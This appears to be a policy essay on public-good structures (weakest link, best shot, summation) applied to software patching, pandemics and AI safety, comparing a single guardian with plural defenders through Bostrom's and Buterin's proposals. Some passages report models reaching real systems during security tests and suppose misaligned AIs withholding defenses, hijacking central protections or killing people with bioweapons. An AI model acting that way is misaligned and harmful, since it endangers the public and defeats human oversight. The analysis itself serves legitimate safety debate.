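
Across the world's users, installing patches is roughly a summation task. If 1 percent of clinics don't install a patch, about 1 percent stay exposed, and each one that later installs it reduces the total damage. Inside a connected network, patching can be a weakest-link task, because an attacker who gets into one machine may be able to reach the rest. If each of a hospital's 500 machines has a 99 percent chance of being up to date, the chance that all 500 are up to date is below 1 percent.

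Software users can have very little time to install a patch. OpenEMR is a free health-record program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. On November 8, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in it and set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses. A handful of attackers could threaten every clinic that had not yet updated, and the public report had shown them where the flaws were.

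A flaw report can therefore make users less safe if the later steps take too long. The Record reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers many old flaws at once and everybody has to update quickly.

#### What attackers have used so far

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. If the total doubled and the share held, attackers would exploit about 1,400 flaws instead of 670. But Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share, because the number of recorded flaws depends partly on who is allowed to record them.

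Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, puts the share at about 1 percent. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that have been exploited. Garrity thinks this suggests the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that attackers don't need new flaws because so many old ones remain unpatched.

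The NCSC's experience supports the second explanation. In early November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software agents that search quickly, thoroughly and cheaply for weaknesses such as a forgotten access key. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

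Hiring another brilliant flaw-finder would have done little to stop those attacks. The money would probably do more good paying for maintainers' time and for help with installing patches. Organizations also have to choose which patches to install first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is, as well as the flaw's severity score.

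### Published classifications of AI safety

Keeping advanced AI safe also involves several tasks, and two publications have classified some of them. AI Impacts applied Barrett's categories in 2016. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, used the three rules.

| Task | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the technical problems of controlling AI | Best shot | AI Impacts |
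| Making research breakthroughs | Best shot | Blomquist and colleagues |
| Developing shared safety standards | Summation | Blomquist and colleagues |
| Monitoring AI development in every jurisdiction | Weakest link | Blomquist and colleagues |
| Not seizing the benefits of AI for one country | Mutual restraint | AI Impacts |

The labels are plausible, but most fit only one stage of the task. We can see where they no longer fit by applying the test from the pandemic section, which is whether others can make up the loss if one defender stops.

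#### Research

One team's breakthrough could help every developer, and if that team stopped, another could make the same discovery. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Best-shot is a reasonable label for the discovery, but better-shot may be more accurate because researchers build on each other's partial results.

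But a safety method protects nobody until developers use it. As with a patch, each developer has to build the method into its own models, because outsiders cannot. The world is still in danger if one powerful developer ignores an excellent method. AI Impacts therefore calls technical safety a single best effort only "in isolation". It expects that governments would seriously attempt to solve the technical problems if they were not racing each other, but a developer in a race may skip a method that would delay it by a few months.

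The discoverer may also keep the method secret, because sharing it can help a rival. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more capable. For example, a better understanding of how a model works can help people supervise it and also help them build a stronger one. Testing procedures, shutdown mechanisms and plans for responding to accidents are easier to share because they add little to what a model can do. For work that adds more, Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of it.

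#### Standards

Writing a standard, unlike following one, is a summation task at most. If one country's experts leave the committee, others can do their work, and a single good draft may be enough.

Blomquist and colleagues compare shared AI standards to the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A ton of such chemicals does the same harm wherever it comes from, so one country can make up for another's extra ton. AI developers can offset one another's accident risk only within limits. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the total risk 9.6 percent. If one becomes careless and its risk rises to 5 percent, the other nine can restore the old total by cutting theirs to about 0.55 percent each. If its risk rises to 20 percent, the others cannot restore the old total even by eliminating their own risk.

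As with laboratory safety, compliance is therefore close to a weakest-link task when one developer is much worse than the rest. In that case, the most important result in a comparison of developers' safeguards, such as the one the research organization FAR.AI made in July 2026, is which developer comes last. The report also warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules, so a standard with gaps may make the worst case more common.

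#### Monitoring

If one country doesn't monitor its AI developers, better monitoring elsewhere won't reveal much about them, so the weakest-link label fits. But it applies only to countries where somebody could build or run a dangerous system. Blomquist and colleagues note that a few countries do most of the advanced development. A careless government with no such developers matters little today, but it would start to matter if developers moved there to avoid supervision or if the necessary computing power became cheap.

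This makes the task easier at present than eradicating smallpox, which could survive in any country, but it may get harder. Some governments may see safety rules as an attempt to keep them from catching up. In a weakest-link task, the others have good reason to offer them money or technical help in return for cooperation.

#### Restraint

Mutual restraint on AI resembles a weakest-link task because other countries cannot make up for one that breaks the agreement. The incentives are worse, though, because a country that breaks the agreement might gain from it, while a defender that neglects its stretch of the dike is flooded along with everyone else.

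Suppose safe, shared development is worth 4 to each country. A country that rushes ahead alone has a 50 percent chance of gaining control worth 10 and a 50 percent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. On average it gets 5, so it rushes ahead even if it fully trusts the others to hold back. If it believed the chance of disaster was 70 percent, it would expect only 3 and would hold back. Governments' beliefs about the danger can therefore determine whether an agreement lasts. AI Impacts similarly attributes the taboo on using nuclear weapons partly to a shared understanding of how serious a nuclear war would be.

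AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead the development of very advanced AI, but so far companies have led it. That adds competitors, though it may also make restraint easier within a country, because companies, unlike governments, can be fined or shut down.

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling all of this a global public good could dilute responsibility, which currently falls mainly on the leading developers and the states that host them. Diluting responsibility would be a mistake in a best-shot task, because naming one provider stops everybody from waiting for someone else to act.

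### Can one unsafe developer undo everyone else's care?

If one developer builds or releases a dangerous system, the care that all the others took may be worthless. Blomquist and colleagues take roughly this view when they write that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. On this view, the task is weakest link. The opposing view is that a dangerous system still has to get past the world's defenses, and that defenders with good AI of their own could stop it. Other people could then make up for a careless developer, though doing so would burden them.

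Cyberattacks are the best evidence so far, because attackers and defenders already use AI. The NCSC attributes the recent attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download and run an open (more precisely, open-weight) model, and its developer can't withdraw it or cut off a user who misuses it. The resellers sell unauthorized access to closed models, so keeping a model closed doesn't fully prevent misuse.

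Defenders have coped with this fairly well, in the sense that good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks and the agents involved are easy to detect. But many organizations didn't follow good practice, and attackers reportedly used one of these tools to break into the European Commission. The agency also warns that future tools may be harder to detect. The dispute is partly about whether to count the attacks that could have been stopped or only those that were.

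#### More attackers

A released model can also increase the number of capable attackers. Suppose ten groups could attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 0.01 percent chance of success per year. The total risk is 0.1 percent. If a released model lets a thousand groups make the same attempt, the risk rises to 9.5 percent. To bring the risk back to 0.1 percent, defenders would have to make each attempt about a hundred times less likely to succeed.

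How many successful attacks society can absorb depends on the harm each one does. Society already lives with thousands of computer break-ins a year and can repair the damage from a few more stolen databases, but even one deliberate release of a pathogen may be too many. The absorption argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for attacks that spread or cannot be undone, and evidence about cybercrime is a poor guide to those attacks.

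#### How much time restraint buys

Attackers can use the most capable model that anyone has released, so for them, releases have a best-shot structure. If nine developers keep their models closed but a tenth releases one just as good, the restraint of the nine achieves very little. If the released model is six months behind the closed ones, defenders have six months to use the stronger models first.

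How much that time helps depends on how much defenders get done in it. Maintainers have published about 90 fixes a month for the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, so in six months they would fix about 540 of the nearly 4,500 reported flaws that remain. At that pace, fixing the rest would take until about the end of 2030. Maintainers may speed up as models get better at writing patches, but the clinics and power companies that use the software would still have to install the patches.

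Open models also help defenders, since a volunteer can use one to check a program's code without asking a company for permission. But an attacker only needs to find a flaw and exploit it, whereas the defender has to find it, fix it and get everybody to install the fix. As long as fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed are the slow steps, making flaws easier for everyone to find probably helps attackers more.

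#### Whether defensive AI can keep up

In the optimistic case, AI will take over the slow steps as well. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses in a system and "blue" agents that defend it in real time. If these agents worked, a small clinic could have protection that only large companies can afford now.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail and try again, while a single mistake by a defender's agent, such as wrongly shutting down a hospital's records, can do as much damage as an attack.

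Attackers' tools are also improving quickly. Two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK's AI Security Institute has built, although it contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by advising organizations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. An organization that exposes less has fewer openings to defend, so it depends less on how fast its maintainers and its own staff can work.

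Careful developers can cause trouble as well as reckless ones. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These companies are among the developers with the most resources to spend on safety. If they also make mistakes, defenses against escaped or misused AI are worth having even if every developer has agreed to the same standard.

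Whether others can absorb one developer's carelessness also depends on how its system compares with theirs. They have stronger systems to defend with if the unsafe developer is well behind, but if it has the most capable system in the world, there may be nothing stronger to stop it. A race makes the second case more likely, because the developer that spends the least time on safety may take the lead.

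Even when absorption works, thousands of hospitals, banks and software maintainers may have to be more careful because one developer skipped a safeguard. Within each of their networks, one missed update can still be enough for an attack to succeed. Varian's rule for summation tasks would put the liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a model about to be released, that will often be the developer, who can test it once before everyone else has to prepare for it.

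## Which tasks favor a single guardian and which a plural shield

A guardian that counts everyone's benefit has no reason to leave the work to others. In the ten-defender model, it would raise the chance of success in summation or best-shot tasks from 75 percent to the optimal 97.5 percent. But if the other defenders stand down and the guardian then fails, through error or capture, nobody is protected.

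If somebody would always step in for a volunteer that broke down, a guardian improves the odds only if it breaks down less than 23 percent of the time. That limit shrinks as the stakes rise. If each defender valued success at 1,000, a volunteer would succeed 99.9 percent of the time and a working guardian 99.99 percent, so the guardian would have to break down less than once in 1,100 occasions. Free riding is therefore the bigger problem for moderate threats, while the guardian's reliability matters more for extreme ones.

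However, governments may not act as though the stakes were that high. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, cites a model in which people who care only about themselves should spend more than 8 percent of national income each year to reduce the danger from AI. Actual spending is far lower, partly because each government hopes others will pay. A single guardian would remove that reason but not the others in the lecture. Future generations cannot vote for its budget, and politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens. A world agency funded by today's governments could neglect the same dangers they do.

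### One guardian against five defenders

The table compares one guardian with five defenders, assuming that the guardian and each defender fail 5 percent of the time. In the last column, a tenth of each defender's failures come from a cause that disables all five at once.

| What leads to disaster | One guardian | Five independent defenders | Five with a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
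| Any single failure | 5% | 23% | 21% |
| Failure of every defender | 5% | 3 in 10 million | 0.5% |

In the first row, the five defenders are like separate zones, where any failure is fatal. In the second, they are like layers that back each other up. Shared failures remove most of the benefit of backups, but they help slightly in the first case because five failures at once do no more damage than one.

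The comparison favors the five defenders because it assumes each is as skilled as the single guardian, though five such defenders may cost five times as much. In the earlier model, a 5 percent failure rate takes about 3 units of effort. If five backups split those 3 units, each fails 55 percent of the time, and all five fail together 5 percent of the time. For the same total effort, independent backups are therefore as safe as the single guardian, and any shared failures make them less safe.

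Several independent defenders do better than a single guardian if some failures have nothing to do with money. Suppose that any organization, however well funded, has a 1 percent chance of a blunder or a takeover that disables it. A single guardian's failure rate can then never fall below 1 percent. If five independent defenders divide 15 units of effort among them, the chance that all five fail is less than one in a million.

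### How the choice depends on the rule

In a best-shot task, a single guardian is cheapest, but several attempts are safer when nobody knows which will work. One guardian can make several attempts itself, but it cannot easily supply a second opinion. If a space agency wrongly calculates that an asteroid will miss, it won't launch any of its spacecraft. For asteroid deflection, it makes sense to name one lead agency but keep at least one other that can check the orbit and launch on its own.

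Extra actors are dangerous when the attempt itself can do harm. Suppose that five countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. Holding back is then a weakest-link task, even though one country could do the spraying alone.

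In a weakest-link task, a single guardian's value depends on whether it can act inside every zone. Suppose ten countries each stop 90 percent of attacks, and a guardian could raise this to 99 percent in any country that admits it. If attackers always choose the weakest country, their success rate stays at 10 percent when nine countries admit the guardian and falls to 1 percent when all ten do.

Partial access helps more against accidents. If each of the ten countries independently faces its own accident, the chance that all ten contain theirs rises from 35 percent without a guardian to 82 percent with access to nine countries and 90 percent with access to all ten. An inspectorate that a few governments shut out could improve laboratory safety a lot but do much less to stop terrorists looking for a pathogen.

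Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* classifies the prevention of biological weapons research as a weakest-link task, and expects AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology to create more such tasks. Calling for a guardian doesn't solve the access problem these tasks share. The World Health Organization already coordinates polio eradication, but this coordination doesn't get its vaccinators safely into Bannu.

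Under summation, central funding ends free riding, and the work can stay with many operators. Dividing the work is also much cheaper when each extra unit of effort costs an operator more than the last. If ten operators share the optimal 4.49 units of effort equally and one breaks down, the chance of disaster rises only from 1.1 to 1.8 percent.

Central operation can be cheaper when most of the cost is paid only once, as with writing a software update. But everyone then depends on the same update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

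### A guardian AI that can reach every zone

In a weakest-link task, defenders cannot do each other's work. An AI with worldwide reach might be able to. The same system could patch every hospital's computers, screen every order for synthetic DNA and analyze wastewater from every city, at little extra cost for each additional place. If either the guardian or the local defender can stop a threat, protection in each zone is the larger of their two efforts. With g for the guardian's effort, the protection that everyone gets is

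F = max(g, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ))

The guardian now has a best-shot task. If three local defenders contribute 2, 5 and 9, protection without the guardian is 2, and a guardian that contributes 6 raises it to 6. The local defenders' efforts then make no difference, so they have a reason to stop. If they stop and the guardian later fails, protection drops to zero, whereas it would have been 2 if the guardian had never existed.

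The model also shows how far local defenses would lapse with a guardian. Suppose each local defender values success at 1,000, and they trust each other enough to reach the best weakest-link equilibrium. Without a guardian, each supplies 6.9 units, and the defense fails 0.1 percent of the time. Now add a guardian that works perfectly 99 percent of the time and not at all the other 1 percent. Local defenses then matter only in that 1 percent of cases, so their success is worth 10 to each defender instead of 1,000. Each defender cuts its effort to 2.3 units, and local defenses fail 10 percent of the time.

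The overall chance of disaster is 10 percent of 1 percent, or 0.1 percent, the same as before. The guardian has saved everyone a lot of effort without making them safer. It would make them safer only if it failed less than 0.1 percent of the time, and the local defenders would then stop altogether.

They also have to judge the guardian correctly. If they believe it fails once in a thousand times when it really fails once in a hundred, they do nothing, and the risk of disaster is 1 percent, ten times what they think it is. This mistake is easy to make because people rarely see a fairly reliable guardian fail.

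Lost defenses may also take years to rebuild. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI in cyber defense, advises defenders to keep human expertise and avoid relying too much on technology or centralizing it too far. Local defenders may need outside pressure to follow this advice, since they benefit from cutting back.

### Bostrom's case for central prevention

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

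He hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

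Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and nobody knows how many it would take to cause devastation with a new weapon. If every order of magnitude from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, halving their number only lowers the chance that there are enough from 100 to 90 percent. Since deterrence doesn't work on such people either, somebody has to stop them in the act.

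For the worst technologies, this is the most extreme kind of weakest-link task. Bostrom writes that it would be unacceptable if "even a single state" failed to put the necessary controls in place. Since some states would refuse, he argues that protection against the full range of black balls requires a global authority that can compel them, or one superpower dominant enough to do so. To illustrate the policing involved, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers respond. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would take many years to build, so starting only after a black ball appeared might be too late.

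Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a black ball counts in favor of such a system, not that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build one. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The dangers of universal surveillance begin the day it starts, but its main benefit comes only if there is a black ball that nothing milder could stop. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a black ball this century, and that in half of those cases a narrower measure, such as a vaccine, would be enough. Universal surveillance then prevents a 10 percent risk. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation, the system is worth building only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Nobody can estimate either risk well,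 but governments with far weaker tools killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century.

Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Correcting a guardian's mistakes requires someone outside it who can recognize them and has the power to act. It is also unclear who would have authority over a guardian AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could become a world government in practice without anyone having chosen it.

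### Buterin's case for plural defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his alternative defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, especially those that don't give a central authority more power. His main worry about central control is that the center is often the source of the risk. He cites the possibility that research funded by major governments caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and the WHO's long delay in acknowledging that the virus spreads through the air.

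In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applies the idea to a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superhuman AI kills almost everybody in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly until it triggers them. Buterin replies that other people would have advanced technology by then too. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection immediately by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

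By the Australian Treasury lecture's figures, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and all three measures together would bring this down to one or fewer. Without the tests, measles would still spread. Cleaner air alone would be enough to make a disease die out if each infected person would otherwise infect only three others. The measures are therefore good backups for each other against moderately contagious diseases, but against the most contagious ones nearly all of them have to work.

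Buterin's defenses would also move the task from weakest link toward summation. If one careless laboratory can start a pandemic, every laboratory has to be safe, and Bostrom's authority would control every place where a disaster could start. Buterin wants people to be able to survive a disaster wherever it starts. If most buildings have clean air and most people learn quickly that they are infected, an escaped pathogen soon stops spreading, and one badly ventilated office adds only a few infections.

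In Buterin's terms, defenders should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt the wolves. He fears that people would have no countermeasures if a single dominant AI turned out to be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. A powerful AI could also take over a top-down defense and use it to attack. A good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, so ordinary people would not need to be sure of winning.

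Buterin acknowledges that this works only if the AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once or persuade people not to defend themselves, and if local authorities do not all depend on the same AI. He says the last condition could go either way, because governments might get lazy and all rely on one supplier.

#### Replies to Buterin

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims directly is better when it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He also expects power to be highly concentrated before the new defenses exist, and fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. In the comments, AI researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lag matters less if both taking over and building the new defenses take years.

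The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also replying to Kokotajlo's post, doubts that people build defenses ahead of time. He asks why, if they did, no AI was ready to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. In other fields, many rich countries entered the COVID-19 pandemic without enough protective equipment, but NASA tested asteroid deflection before any known asteroid required it.

Another objection is that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. If the leading AIs were misaligned and cooperating, they could withhold important defenses or build them badly. Even thousands of competing developers might not help much if they all trained their models on similar data with similar methods, because the models could share the same faults. If half of all failures were shared, five defenders that each failed 5 percent of the time would all fail at once 2.5 percent of the time, only half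 as often as a single guardian.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* warns that a better defense against one enemy can encourage another to attack. In its example, a country builds walls to stop an invasion. A neighbor has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen but never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. The essay recommends more attention to alliances and political institutions, and in this case an alliance with the neighbor might have been safer than the walls.

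A defense made up of several AIs can also have a weakest link, which is the kind of attack it handles worst. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a hostile AI might need to win in only one domain, such as biology or computer security, to defeat the rest of the defense. It could also break laws that the defenders had to obey. Five AIs that each guard a different domain can back each other up only if some of them can also cover another's domain.

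### One AGI project or several

The same disagreement arises over who should build the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading efforts in the United States and its allies. A single project would have no Western rivals to race, but it might provoke China to speed up. It would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Above all, it would concentrate power. The government could require it to share access and submit to checks, but abandoning such rules would be easier than getting rid of real competitors. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would be worse.

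Critics of that conclusion argue that one unsafe AGI is enough to cause disaster, and supporters reply that one safe AGI might be enough to prevent it. Suppose that each project independently has a 40 percent chance of producing a safe AGI. With five projects, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one AGI is safe, so five are far better than one if a single safe AGI is enough. But there is only a 1 percent chance that all five are safe, so five are far worse than one if a single unsafe AGI is fatal.

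A good project could help the others by publishing a method for making AI safe, or by showing convincingly that ordinary training produces dangerous AI. The critics doubt that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets. They add that evidence of danger might help mainly by persuading a government to stop the other projects, which would itself be a form of central control.

The risk of theft also supports the bad-apple side. If thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing one central project's model, but only a 33 percent chance with each of three smaller projects, they have a 70 percent chance of getting at least one of the three. The smaller projects' models would have to be much less dangerous than the central one to offset this higher risk.

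One supporter of several projects thinks the good-apple view fits AI for the next few years but could stop fitting once AI can design weapons that could end civilization. This seems right, since society can recover from a few more stolen databases but perhaps not from a single released pathogen.

### Mixed designs

Many tasks have some parts that suit a central body and others that suit many defenders. The table suggests how to divide these parts for the four threats examined earlier.

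| Threat | What a central body could do | What to leave to several defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Fund the search and name a lead agency for deflection | Checking orbits and keeping a second launcher ready |
| Pandemics | Fund vaccine research and set laboratory standards | Making vaccines, watching for outbreaks and cleaning the air |
| Software flaws | Pay maintainers and coordinate reports | Looking for flaws and installing patches |
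| Dangerous AI | Test the most capable models and set minimum safeguards | Defending networks with AI from more than one developer |

Central research with local deployment works well when the research is expensive and its results are easy to copy. Forethought suggests a version for AI in which one project builds the underlying models and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. This would spread commercial power more widely, but every company's product would inherit any hidden fault in the shared models.

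Another option is to reduce the number of weak links without going down to one. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so laboratories would not need their own machines. If 10,000 laboratories each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting someone make a dangerous sequence, it would almost certainly happen somewhere every year. With five equally careful companies, the chance would be 0.5 percent per year. Five companies are also few enough to inspect, and if one fails, the others can keep supplying hospitals and researchers.

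*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a coalition with several circles of members. A small group of governments would assess the worst AI threats and prepare countermeasures, with private companies doing much of the work. Larger circles would include the countries that supply key technology and the public institutes that test AI, and would share guidance that could later become formal standards. This suits threat assessment, because a few capable countries can produce results that all members can use. It does less about developers in countries outside the coalition, who could ignore the standards.

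Any design with a strong center also has to keep local defenses from lapsing. Minimum standards can help if inspectors test the local defenses with the central system switched off. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests holding owners liable for the harm when an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or power company would then have its own reason to stay secure, however good the central protection seemed.

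Even Buterin wants some central power in reserve. The criticism he finds most compelling is that dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, before the world can build all these defenses. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week.

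This arrangement is very good at stopping AI in an emergency, but it also often stops AI when there is no need. Suppose that each body makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time. The chips would keep running in an emergency only if all three bodies wrongly signed, which would happen in one emergency in 8,000. In ordinary times, at least one body would wrongly refuse to sign about once every seven weeks. If two signatures out of three were enough, a wrongful shutdown would happen only about once every two and a half years, but the chips would keep running in 0.7 percent of emergencies. These figures assume that the three bodies judge independently. If they all relied on the same intelligence report, requiring three signatures would be little better than requiring one.
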